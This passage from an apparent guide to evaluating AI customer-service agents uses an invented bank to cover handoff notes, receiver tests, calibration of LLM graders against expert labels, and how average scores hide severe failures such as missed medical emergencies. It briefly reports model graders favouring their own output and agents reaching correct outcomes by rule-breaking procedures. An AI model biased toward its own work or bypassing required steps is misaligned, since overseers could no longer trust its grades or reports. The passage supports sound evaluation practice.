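The best-known evidence comes from a 2014 study in nine hospitals. Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm to patients by 30% after the hospitals introduced I-PASS, according to *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022). The hospitals adopted a whole programme for improving handoffs, not just a form, so the figures don't show what the form alone would achieve.

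Stenquist and colleagues adapted the format for bone and joint surgery at two hospitals, and assessed 705 written handoffs before and after the change. Eighteen months later, eight of nine required elements appeared more often. Readmissions, infections and other complications did not change significantly. The study covered 1,984 patients, compared with more than 10,000 in the 2014 study, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The reviewers recorded only whether each element was present, and Stenquist and colleagues acknowledge that this method can't measure a handoff's accuracy. The bank couldn't measure accuracy by counting filled fields either.

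Staff may also stop using a form that takes too much effort. Kapuria and colleagues describe a pilot at a large hospital in Atlanta, where 79% of survey respondents were satisfied with handoffs, but staff used the new written tool only 45% of the time and abandoned it when the project ended. In interviews, doctors objected to completing it for every patient, including stable ones. Some doubted that the night staff read it. Many preferred the hospital's chat system, where they could get a reply.

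An AI service can keep filling in long forms, but the fraud team could easily tire of reading them. The bank should put the restriction and the deadline at the top of the note and test whether specialists notice them when they have twenty other cases waiting.

### Notes written by models

Doctors have also tested whether a model can write the handoff note. Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, trained a version of Llama 2, now a very old model, on records from a New York emergency department. The notes were for the doctors taking over patients admitted to the hospital.

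The model's notes scored much higher than the doctors' on automatic measures. On ROUGE-2, which measures how many two-word sequences a text shares with a reference note, the model's notes scored 0.322 and the doctors' scored 0.088. On another measure, which estimates how well the source records support a text, the model's notes scored 0.691 and the doctors' scored 0.456.

Three emergency doctors then rated both notes for 50 patients, giving 150 ratings of each kind. They preferred the human notes on every measure of quality. On a scale from 1 to 5, the model's notes averaged 4.04 for usefulness and 4.06 for safety, compared with 4.36 and 4.50 for the human notes. In 13 of the 150 ratings (8.7%), a reviewer saw a potentially serious safety risk because the model's note was incomplete. No reviewer saw a risk that serious from gaps in a human note. Invented facts were rare, and the reviewers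 thought they posed little or no danger.

The automatic measures gave the wrong ranking partly because they give higher scores to texts that closely resemble the source or the reference. Doctors write tersely, use jargon and add things they know that aren't in the records, which lowers their scores. The researchers had also trained the model to write like the edited reference notes. A bank that scored its handoff notes by their similarity to a sample note could make the same mistake, because a note might share most of its words with the sample but leave out "do not send the replacement".

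Newer studies are more favourable to models, although they cover notes for patients leaving hospital or moving to another doctor's care. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six doctors in Seoul wrote notes for 50 test cases, first by hand and then by editing a model's draft. Independent reviewers gave the unedited drafts 4.34 out of 5 for completeness and the handwritten notes 4.03. The median writing time fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds, but the doctors may have been faster partly because they had worked on the same cases about an hour earlier.

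An audit of the 50 drafts found that six omitted details and one described a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. The doctors had left out the same details in 21 of the 36 corresponding handwritten notes, so the omissions may not have been important. Five of the six doctors removed the invented splint and dressing, but the least experienced left them in.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital. The AI summaries were unedited output from GPT-4o, and the reviewers didn't know which summaries were which. Both kinds had a median total score of 14 out of 15. The model's summaries were less complete but more concise, and these differences cancelled out in the total. Comparing only the totals would have missed a gap in whether reviewers would trust the summaries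 in routine care, where both reviewers accepted 95.5% of the doctors' summaries and 85.3% of the model's.

*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) reports a small randomised trial in Kyoto in which 17 doctors wrote discharge summaries and referral letters for six simulated patients. LLM drafts that doctors had edited scored highest in most areas of quality, and unedited drafts scored lowest. Compared with writing from scratch, editing a draft took about a minute less for discharge summaries and about a minute more for referral letters, but neither difference was statistically significant. The drafts came from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small model chosen for speed, so a current model would probably do better.

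These studies suggest that a model can write a useful first draft and that omissions deserve at least as much attention as invented details. The results for unedited drafts are the relevant ones here, because the bank's service sends its notes without anyone editing them. All four studies relied on reviewers' judgments of the notes, and none measured whether the next doctor treated the patient correctly.

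### Testing the receiver

A receiver test gives the note to someone who hasn't seen the case and measures what they do with it. For the bank, that means a fraud specialist working in a copy of the bank's systems, with a simulated customer available to answer questions. The specialist can read the note but not the original conversation. The bank records whether the specialist:

- asks the customer for something the note should have contained
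- repeats an action that the service has already completed
- breaks a restriction
- takes the correct next step before the deadline

Code can check most of this from the trace and the final state. The test shouldn't penalise every repeated question, because the fraud team's own rules may require a second identity check. The copy of the card system should let the specialist send the replacement, even though the real system would block it, so the test can show whether the note made the hold clear.

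KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, ran receiver tests on programming agents. They interrupted one agent during a repair, froze its files, and had a second agent take over with either the files alone or the files and some account of the earlier work. They did this at 181 points in 75 tasks, with three models as the receiver. These are the results when Qwen took over from another copy of itself.

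| What the second agent received | Median number of steps | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 | 46.4% |
| Files and the full record of earlier steps | 41 | 52.5% |
| Files and a prose summary | 53 | 51.4% |
| Files and structured notes | 55 | 50.8% |

Any account of the earlier work cut the median number of steps by 20% to 59% across the three receiving models. The gains in tasks solved were smaller and less consistent, from 1 to 15 percentage points. A test that recorded only success would have made the notes look almost worthless for some models, because a capable receiver can often work out what happened, given enough time. At the bank, this would take up some of the customer's time too.

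In 61 of the 181 cases, the first agent had already fixed the fault before the interruption, and the second only had to avoid undoing the repair. Including these easy cases raises the success rate without testing much. In the 110 cases where work remained, agents with only the files succeeded 14% to 24% of the time, depending on the model. With the most helpful account of the earlier work, they succeeded 24% to 28% of the time.

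Structured notes had no clear advantage over prose here, unlike in HSC-Bench. The full record saved the most steps, but it made the agent's median first input 87,000 characters long, compared with about 10,000 for either kind of notes. A fraud specialist can't read the full record in seconds as a model can, so the bank should give its specialists the short note and a link to the full conversation, and count how often they have to open it.

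The bank can find out whether a failure comes from the note or the receiver by running each case with the service's note, with an expert's reference note, and with no note. A different specialist should handle each version, since anyone who has seen the case already knows the answer.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Succeeds with the reference note, fails with the service's note | The service's note is at fault |
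| Fails with both notes | The receiver lacks training, tools or authority |
| Succeeds equally quickly without a note | The case is too easy to test the note |

A few specialists will vary in skill, so the bank needs to rotate them across many cases before trusting the comparison. It can run far more trials with a language model as the receiver, and use people for the cases where a mistake would be expensive. To find out which of the six items each team depends on, the bank could remove one item at a time from the reference note, as Sun and colleagues did with their fields.

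The bank can also ask specialists questions before they start. In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) propose asking receivers to explain the situation, apply what they know and identify what is still unresolved. Restating the note isn't enough, since someone can repeat "the replacement is on hold" without realising that releasing it is their job. A better question is "The customer rings and asks you to send the card today. What do you do?" The researchers haven't tested their proposal. They note that the documentation for Microsoft Copilot Studio, Intercom Fin and Salesforce Agentforce describes passing the conversation or a summary to a human colleague, but not checking whether the colleague has understood it.

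After launch, the bank can measure how often customers come back about the same problem. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used this measure at the Chinese shopping company Alibaba in August 2024, covering 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats. The company randomly assigned some workers to supervise an AI agent and take over when it ran into trouble. After 43% of all chats, the customer contacted the company again about the same issue within seven days. The bank would therefore need to know its usual rate before blaming a handoff for a repeat call.

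Human takeover preserved the quality of service when the AI agent had met a technical problem it couldn't solve. It worked less well when the AI agent escalated a chat because the customer was already frustrated. Workers then sent fewer messages and did less to find information or offer solutions. Taking over earlier helped them stay engaged. The experiment didn't vary what the workers knew about the conversation, so it can't show whether better notes would have helped. The findings give the bank a reason to record how long the customer had been waiting before the transfer, because a specialist may receive all six items and still get the case too late.

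## Checking automated graders against expert review

The invented bank uses a model grader to decide whether an answer follows from the documents, whether a refusal gives the true reason, and whether a handoff note is complete. If the grader is too lenient, all three scores will be too high, and rerunning the tests won't reveal the problem. The bank therefore has to *calibrate* the grader, which means comparing its verdicts with those of people who know the work and measuring how often it is wrong.

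### Labelling answers without seeing the grader's verdict

Experts in card services first label a set of answers as good or bad. They shouldn't see the grader's verdicts beforehand, because people may defer to a label they have already seen. The bank should also keep this set separate from the examples it used to write the grader's instructions, since a grader may do well on those examples and badly on new ones. *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025), a guide based on their course for engineers and managers, recommends measuring a grader on separate labels of this kind and having a person check every label by hand.

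Suppose the experts' set contains 100 good answers and 100 bad ones. The grader passes 98 of the good answers and 40 of the bad ones, so it agrees with the experts on 158 of 200, or 79%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa removes it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement the bank would expect if the grader assigned the same number of passes at random. The grader passes 69% of the answers and half are good, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 0.31, or 50%. Kappa is therefore (0.79 − 0.50)/0.50, or 0.58.

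Both measures change with the mix of answers, even if the grader treats each kind of answer exactly as before.

| | Half of the answers are good | 86.2% of the answers are good |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, bank's grader | 79% | 92.8% |
| Kappa, bank's grader | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Agreement, a grader that passes everything | 50% | 86.2% |
| Kappa, a grader that passes everything | 0 | 0 |

Kappa identifies the useless grader, but neither kappa nor the agreement rate shows how often the bank's grader passes bad answers. Most managers would probably be satisfied with 92.8% agreement. The grader fails 2% of good answers and passes 40% of bad ones, so the bank should report the two error rates separately.

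If about 14% of answers are bad, experts have to read more than 700 to find 100 bad ones. Giving them mostly answers that the grader failed would be quicker, but the set would then contain few of the bad answers it passes, and the 40% would look much lower. Old complaints are another source, though failures that customers noticed may also be easier for the grader to detect.

### Correcting a 90% pass rate

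Now suppose the grader passes 90% of 1,000 new answers. Let θ be the true share of good ones. The passes consist of 98% of the good answers and 40% of the bad ones, so

0.90 = 0.98θ + 0.40(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (0.90 − 0.40) / (0.98 − 0.40) = 0.862.

The true rate is therefore about 86.2%. In general, the bank subtracts the pass rate for bad answers from the overall pass rate, then divides by the difference between the pass rates for good and bad answers. The formula dates from 1978 and comes from medical screening, where tests also make two kinds of error. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to model graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

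Of the 1,000 answers, about 862 are good and 138 are bad. The grader passes 845 of the good ones and 55 of the bad ones, so about 6% of the answers it passes are bad. With these error rates, its raw score is too high when the true share of good answers is below about 95% and too low when it is above that. If every answer were good, for example, the grader would pass only 98% of them.

The 86.2% is also uncertain, because the grader's error rates were estimated from only 200 labels. Lee and colleagues give a formula for a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. For the bank, the interval runs from about 81% to 94%. An ordinary interval around the raw 90% would be narrower, from 88% to 92%, but only because it ignores the grader's mistakes.

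The correction becomes unstable when the grader passes good and bad answers at similar rates. For the bank's grader, the two rates differ by 0.58, so an error of one percentage point in the overall pass rate changes the estimate by 1.7 points. If a grader passed 95% of good answers and 85% of bad ones, the difference would be 0.10, and the same error would change the estimate by ten points. If the rates were equal, the grader's verdicts would contain no information about whether an answer was good, and the formula would divide by zero. The formula can also give impossible results. If the bank's grader passed 99% of answers, the estimate would be 101.7%, which would suggest that the error rates were wrong or no longer applied.

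If the experts instead read 200 randomly chosen answers and counted the good ones, the bank's margin would be about 4.8 points either way, compared with about 6.4 for the corrected grader score. This kind of correction is most useful when the grader is already good. Lee and colleagues examined seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies, and found that none was accurate enough to give a more precise result than the same number of human labels used alone. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to do so.

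### Combining many grader scores with a few expert labels

The bank can get a better estimate by combining expert review with the automated grader. *Prediction-powered inference* takes the experts' average on a random sample and uses the grader to adjust for chance differences between the sample and the full set of cases.

Suppose the grader scores 10,000 answers and passes 90%. Experts read a random 200 of them and pass 174, or 87%. The grader passed 182 of the same 200, or 91%, so the sample was probably slightly better than the full set. The method therefore subtracts one percentage point from the experts' 87%, which gives an estimate of 86% for the full set. Subtracting the grader's four-point overestimate on the sample from its 90% pass rate on the full set also gives 86%.

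A refined version, PPI++, gives the adjustment a weight, λ:

estimate = experts' average + λ × (grader's average on all answers − grader's average on the sample)

The bank chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. With the grader's error rates, λ is about 0.77, and the estimate is 86.2% with a margin of error of about 3.6 points. Without the grader, the experts would have to read about 350 answers to get an equally precise estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that λ falls towards zero as the grader gets worse. With a poor grader, the estimate therefore relies almost entirely on the expert labels, whereas the correction formula gives erratic results.

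The expert sample has to represent the answers that the bank wants to measure. The set of 100 good and 100 bad answers would be unsuitable because its even split would not reflect the share of bad answers among them. Lee and colleagues show that the correction formula still works with such a set, as long as the grader's two error rates are the same on new answers, so the bank can use the formula when it has no other labels. For regular monitoring, it should draw a fresh random sample and use prediction-powered inference.

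### When a grader favours one service

Suppose the bank is choosing between two models for its service, and one of them is also the grader. Both give good answers 86.2% of the time. The grader passes 98% of good answers from either model, but it passes 40% of its own bad answers and only 20% of the other model's. It would therefore score its own answers at 90% and the other model's at 87.2%. Correcting both scores with the error rates measured on the grader's own answers would bring its score down to the true 86.2% but the other model's down to 81.4%, widening the gap from 2.8 points to 4.8.

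Fiedler found a more extreme case using multiple-choice biology questions. Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 answered the questions, and Mistral Large judged whether the answers were correct.

| Method | Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 |
| Raw grader verdicts | −12.7 |
| Correction formula, same error rates for both models | −33.0 |
| Correction formula, separate error rates | −0.2 |
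| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 |

The interval for the −33.0 estimate excluded zero, so a reader who trusted it would have confidently concluded that the better model was much worse. Using separate error rates gave an estimate near zero, but its interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly identified the better model but exaggerated its lead. The basic problem was that Mistral Large barely distinguished Gemma 3's correct answers from its wrong ones. Its pass rates for correct and wrong answers differed by only 0.09 for Gemma 3, compared with 0.38 for Qwen 2.5.

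On mathematics questions, where the grader was better and the two models were almost equal, the shared correction still gave Qwen 2.5 a clear lead of 8.9 points. Fiedler recommends checking the grader's error rates separately for each model before using one correction for both. The bank would have to repeat this check whenever it changed the service's model, which would add to the cost of every upgrade.

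Mistral Large was not judging its own answers, so its errors were not caused by *self-preference*, a grader's tendency to rate its own work too highly. If the bank asked a model with this bias to choose between its own handoff note and a fraud specialist's, the model might choose its own even if the specialist's was better.

More capable graders may still favour their own output. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce this self-preference and could increase it. But the size of the effect seems to depend on the task. In Garg's *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (2026), models with different trained characters scored the same stories and only slightly favoured those from their own character or model family.

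Husain and Shankar think it is usually fine for the same model to do the work and grade it if the grader answers a narrow pass-or-fail question. They advise against it for open-ended judgements of quality. The distinction is sensible because "Does the table of charges mention a waiver?" depends less on taste than "Which note is better?" But a model that misread the table when writing the answer could misread it again when grading. The bank can test for this by having experts label answers from the grader's own model and from another model, then comparing the grader's error rates on each set. A higher score for its own answers doesn't prove bias, because they may be better.

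### Finding failures that the grader missed

After launch, the bank also wants to know how many serious failures reach customers. Suppose the grader screens 10,000 conversations and flags 400 as suspicious. Experts read a random sample of 200 flagged conversations and another of 300 unflagged ones.

| | Conversations | Read by experts | Serious failures found | Estimate for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
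| Flagged | 400 | 200 | 60 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 9,600 | 300 | 3 | 96 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 63 | 216 |

This is *stratified sampling*. The bank divides the conversations into groups, samples each group, and weights the results by group size. Experts read half of the flagged conversations, so each failure they found there represents two. Each failure they found among the others represents 32. The weighted estimate is 216 failures, of which the grader flagged 120, or 56%. If the bank ignored the weights, it would see 63 failures in 500 conversations and estimate 1,260 in total.

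The estimate of 96 failures is based on only 3 failures in 300 conversations. The 95% Wilson interval, which suits small counts, runs from about 0.34% to 2.9%, or 33 to 278 failures in a group of 9,600. The estimate for flagged conversations is much more precise, at roughly 102 to 138 failures, so almost all the uncertainty in the total comes from conversations the grader did not flag. The total could plausibly be anywhere from about 150 to 400.

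If the experts had found no failures in the 300, the bank still couldn't assume that there were none in the 9,600. If 96 of the 9,600 were failures, a random sample of 300 would miss all of them about 5% of the time.

With the same 500 readings, the bank would get the most precise estimate of total serious failures if experts read about 80 flagged conversations and 420 unflagged ones. But a flagged conversation is 30 times as likely to contain a serious failure, and the bank can put right each failure that experts find, so reading 200 flagged conversations is a reasonable compromise.

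Without the random sample of unflagged conversations, the bank would report 120 failures and not know about the other 96. It could also conclude that the service had improved when the grader had only become worse at finding failures. If a new grader flagged only 200 conversations and 30% of them were serious failures, the count would fall to 60 even if the service hadn't changed. The conversations a grader misses also aren't random, because a confident closing message can mislead it.

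Targeted searches can't replace the random sample. Husain and Shankar suggest looking at unusually long conversations, repeated attempts and negative feedback, which are good places to find new kinds of failure. But if 20 of the 100 longest conversations contain a failure, the bank learns almost nothing about the thousands of short ones. For example, a customer who wrongly believes a replacement card is free may leave after two messages and give the service a good rating.

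### The Parkinson's chatbot

Doctors in Germany applied a similar method to jAImes, a public chatbot that answers questions about Parkinson's disease. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* (Lange, Mardi and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 2,035 conversations from 129 days of use, starting in November 2025. A separate model, Mistral Medium, rated 88.6% of the conversations as good, 11.0% as partly adequate and 0.4% as inadequate.

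The model also flagged 212 conversations for human review, and negative or mixed user feedback brought the number to 224. Lange screened these and passed 45 to two neurologists, each with more than ten years' experience in movement disorders. The neurologists confirmed five critical failures. In three of them, the user had expressed suicidal thoughts and the chatbot had not followed its emergency procedure. One of those users received no crisis contacts.

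The neurologists also read a random sample of 100 of the 1,803 conversations that the model had rated as good. Four contained critical errors, which the neurologists would have missed if they had read only the flagged conversations. That is a rate of 4%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. If the rate held for the whole group, about 72 conversations would contain critical errors, with a 95% interval from about 29 to 177.

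All four were errors about medicines. The chatbot recommended an unsuitable drug for dementia in Parkinson's disease, suggested a drug for tremor that is not a first choice, misstated how long a slow-release medicine lasts, and mistook one medicine for another. These mistakes are hard to notice without specialist knowledge, whereas almost any reader would notice a mention of suicide. But these results don't establish that the model catches every mishandled crisis, because such cases are rare and a sample of 100 could easily contain none.

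The bank can add its two estimates because it put each conversation in exactly one of two groups and sampled both at random. Lange and colleagues warn that the five and four critical failures in their Parkinson's study can't be added to give an overall rate. The model's rating and its recommendation for review were separate judgements, so the two groups didn't cover each conversation exactly once. At least eight of the 232 conversations with lower ratings were in neither group. The neurologists also read every conversation in the random sample but saw only the 45 flagged ones that Lange had selected.

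The study has other weaknesses. The chatbot's developer and the president of the foundation that runs it are among the authors, although neither judged conversations. The automatic review ran only once, after the 129 days had ended, so nobody could have used it to help the suicidal users at the time. A bank that handles reports of stolen cards should run its grader daily. The researchers have since changed the chatbot's emergency procedure, and it now responds correctly to the message that it had answered without offering crisis contacts.

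### When experts disagree

All of these corrections treat the experts' verdicts as correct. The two neurologists each read a different half of the 100 conversations, which let them cover more but made it impossible to measure how often they agreed. They initially marked five conversations as critical and dropped one after discussing the borderline cases. Lange and colleagues plan to have both reviewers read some of the same conversations in future.

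The bank has even more reason to do this, because one verdict on an unflagged conversation changes its estimate by 32 failures. If a second expert decided that one of the three failures wasn't serious, the estimate for that group would fall from 96 to 64. If the first expert had overlooked one, it would rise to 128.

Written criteria prevent some disagreements. The bank already has rules for judging whether each claim is grounded, and it needs similar rules for judging whether a failure is serious. When several people label answers, Husain and Shankar recommend that they draft definitions of pass and fail with examples, label the same traces separately, and measure their agreement with kappa. The reviewers then discuss their differences, revise the definitions and repeat the process until agreement is consistently high. Husain and Shankar prefer pass or fail to a scale from 1 to 5, because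 people disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4 and tend to choose the middle to avoid a hard decision.

Experts' criteria also change as they read more answers, which Husain and Shankar call *criteria drift*. An expert may not realise that a vague delivery date is unacceptable until they see a tenth customer ask where their card is. When this happens, the bank should relabel the earlier answers under the new rule. Otherwise, the grader will appear to make mistakes when it is only disagreeing with outdated labels.

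For most small and medium-sized companies, Husain and Shankar would avoid disagreement by giving one expert the final say. This is cheaper and gives the grader a consistent standard. But it can't show whether another competent person would have reached the same verdict, and that expert's blind spots carry over into every corrected score. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes correcting a grader's errors separately for different groups of answers. It warns that flaws in human labels carry over into the correction, and that the correction may not protect groups missing from the labelled data. If the bank's labels include no joint accounts, the bank shouldn't assume that error rates estimated from those labels apply to joint accounts.

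The bank handles cards, fraud and complaints, and one person is unlikely to know enough about all three. It could name one expert in each area to settle disputes and have a second person independently label some of the same cases. The bank can then compare the grader's agreement with each person to their agreement with each other. If two card specialists agree with a kappa of only 0.6, a grader that reaches 0.58 with either of them may be about as consistent as another specialist, and the criteria probably need more work than the grader. If the specialists reach 0.9 and the grader still reaches only 0.58, the problem is with the grader.

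Some answers can't be judged from the information available. Anthropic suggests letting a model grader return "Unknown" in such cases, so that it doesn't produce an unfounded reason for a verdict. The bank should send the unknowns to experts, who also need the option to answer "Unknown". It should report how many unknowns the grader returned, because counting them as passes would hide the cases that were hardest for the grader. Anthropic also suggests using a separate grader for each criterion.

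Reviewers also get tired, which Anthropic lists among the weaknesses of reading traces by hand. Fatigue is a particular risk with unflagged conversations, because 99 out of 100 are fine and a reviewer can easily start to skim. The bank can mix flagged and unflagged conversations in random order and hide the flags. About one in eight would then contain a serious failure, which should keep reviewers more alert, and the pile a conversation came from would no longer show whether the grader had flagged it. The bank can also add a few conversations with known failures and count how many each reviewer catches. Husain and Shankar recommend building a review screen that shows the trace next to its result, such as the actual status of card 4417, so that experts don't have to search for it.

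If each conversation takes six minutes to read, an expert would need 50 hours to read the 500 in the sample. A second expert, without seeing the first verdicts, could then read all 63 conversations marked as serious failures and a random 100 of the others, which would take about 16 more hours. The second expert would be checking for false alarms in the first group and for failures that the first expert missed in the second.

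A grader also needs maintenance. Husain and Shankar say it requires more than 100 labelled examples and some work every week. They suggest reading at least 100 fresh traces in each review cycle, typically every two to four weeks, and 10 to 20 a week in between. Anthropic, however, considers occasional human review sufficient once a grading system is robust. The bank could reasonably read fewer traces in a quiet month, but it should measure the error rates again whenever it changes the grader, its instructions or the model that runs the service.

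## How an average score hides severe failures

Even if every test case is judged correctly, combining the verdicts into one score can hide the worst failures. Suppose the invented bank's engineers rewrite the service's instructions to make it more helpful. They run the old version, A, and the new one, B, on the same 1,000 cases.

| What the service should do | Cases | Version A succeeds | Version B succeeds |
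|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question | 600 | 570 (95%) | 591 (98.5%) |
| Change an account | 250 | 235 (94%) | 240 (96%) |
| Refuse | 60 | 42 (70%) | 33 (55%) |
| Hand the case to a person | 90 | 54 (60%) | 45 (50%) |
| All | 1,000 | 901 (90.1%) | 909 (90.9%) |

A manager who saw only the bottom row would release version B, even though it misses 27 of the refusals it should make, up from 18, and fails 45 of the customers who need a person, up from 36.

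### How the failures disappear

Common requests have the most effect on the average. The test set has ten times as many answer cases as refusal cases, so a gain of one percentage point on answers cancels a fall of ten points on refusals. If B had failed all 60 refusal cases, its overall score would still have been 87.6%. Matching the test set to real traffic would hide these failures even more, because refusal cases are rarer in real traffic.

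Good results also offset bad ones in an average. B got 26 more questions and account changes right than A but 18 fewer refusals and handoffs, and the average reflects only the net gain of eight. The bank could give each of the four groups equal weight, which would put A ahead by 79.8% to 74.9%. But if A then improved to 100% on questions and account changes, its refusal score could fall from 70% to 59% without lowering that average. Good results can also offset bad ones within a single task. GPT-5.4 met most of HSC-Bench's requirements but completed only about half of the tasks without an error.

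An average also gives every failure the same weight, however harmful it is. Each failed case lowers the score by a tenth of a point, whether the service omitted a delivery time or gave card details to an impostor. B has fewer failures than A, 91 against 99, but nine more missed refusals.

Even the score for one kind of request can hide frequent failures among a small group of customers. Suppose 20 of the 250 account changes involve joint accounts, and eight of B's ten failures are among them. B then succeeds for 60% of joint accounts and 99% of the others, a gap that doesn't show in its scores of 96% on account changes and 90.9% overall.

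### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

The results of one medical study show several of these problems. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that offers health guidance, including how soon to see a doctor. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it within days, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 descriptions of patients and made 16 versions of each, which gave 960 responses. The versions varied the patient's race and sex, whether there were obstacles to getting care, and whether the message included a remark such as a friend saying it was nothing serious. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

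Three doctors set the correct level for each description. Half of the descriptions had one correct level, and the rest had two acceptable ones. The figures below for all 960 responses are sums of the counts in the supplementary tables to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

| Responses | Number | Correct or acceptable | Too little urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
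| All | 960 | 81% | 5% |
| One correct level | 480 | 66% | 9% |
| Emergencies | 64 | 48% | 52% |
| Asthma emergencies only | 32 | 12.5% | 87.5% |

In 33 of its 64 responses to emergencies, ChatGPT Health told patients they could wait a day or two. Those 64 responses were less than 7% of the total, so getting all of them wrong would have lowered the overall score by less than seven percentage points.

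The 52% is an average of very different results. The emergencies covered only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one case, ChatGPT Health identified rising carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. In a separate run of 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the main artery, it directed every patient to the emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how a condition is developing.

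Some of the study's other results resemble the bank's versions A and B. Adding test results and vital signs to the descriptions raised accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9% in cases with one correct level, with the largest gain among minor complaints. In emergencies, accuracy fell from 53.1% to 43.8%. There were so few emergencies that the fall could easily be due to chance, but a developer who looked only at the overall gain would have had no reason to investigate it.

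The researchers also checked whether a banner with a crisis line appeared when patients described suicidal thoughts. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message gave only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when the message added normal laboratory results. Engineers could reproduce this failure every time, but an average of 50% would make the banner seem to appear at random.

### Replies and retests

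Critics objected to both the sample and the format. In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), one reviewer rightly pointed out that race, sex and the other variations barely changed the answers, so the researchers had not run 960 separate tests. The 64 emergency responses came from four descriptions of two conditions, which is enough to show that ChatGPT Health can miss an emergency but not to estimate how often it does. Adding the 128 classic emergencies would lower the miss rate from 52% to 17%, and choosing other conditions would change it again. The bank's 60 refusal cases would have the same weakness if their author had taken five stories and changed the names.

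OpenAI objected to the study's format. Medical Economics quotes a spokesperson as saying that the product is designed for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, whereas the study tested single recommendations, each based on one message. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment (Healthcare Brew, 2026), but that disclaimer does little to help a person with asthma who asks how soon to see a doctor.

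Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the format objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the basic version of each of the 60 descriptions to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They varied whether the message used the study's structured wording or a patient's own style, and whether the model had to reply with a letter for the level of urgency or could write freely.

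| Wording | Reply | Accuracy, all descriptions | Emergencies given too little urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Structured | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's style | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |

Average accuracy differed by at most six points across the four formats, but the error rate in emergencies ranged from 17% to 50%. The higher figures don't necessarily mean worse advice. In free text, models typically told a patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis to check their ketones, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the reading was high. The grading models had to assign each reply one of the four levels and recorded "within 24 to 48 hours". A doctor who checked a sample of the advice rated most of it safe and doubted that the asthma case had to count as an emergency.

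The retest weakens the claim that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies, but it does not show that the product is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself, which was unavailable in their region. The model also wrote a new reply for each format, so the experiment can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in its grade. An earlier version of their paper reported only a smaller experiment, in which natural messages improved the results. They no longer claim that this is true in general.

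Other tests have found similar errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots gave the 24-to-48-hour recommendation for every emergency they missed. They often recognised a severe deterioration but chose a lower urgency level because the patient lacked a standard warning sign, such as active suicidal intent, much as ChatGPT Health did when the asthma patient could still speak.

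OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), published in June, describes a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, as better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. Doctors who compared replies found that it missed fewer warning signs than older models did. But the main result combines scores from several health tests, and OpenAI gives no separate error rate for emergencies. In a later test of three chatbots on questions about breathing problems, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found that ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in 4.7% of its 150 responses and in 8% of the 50 high-risk ones. For Grok 4.1, the figures were 13.3% and 22%. All three chatbots did worse on the high-risk questions than they did overall. These results come from different questions and from general chatbots, so they can't show how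 much ChatGPT Health has improved.

### A correct outcome that hides a broken procedure

Separating the severe cases doesn't help if the test passes a run that should fail. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured how often agents reach the right outcome improperly. Their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, starts with a benchmark's own verdict on each run and adds four consistency checks. For the bank's lost-card case, the checks might look like this.

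| Check | What the grader compares | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The rules with the agent's actions | The service cancels the card before checking the customer's identity |
| Policy faithfulness | The rules with what the agent tells the customer about them | It says that the first replacement is free |
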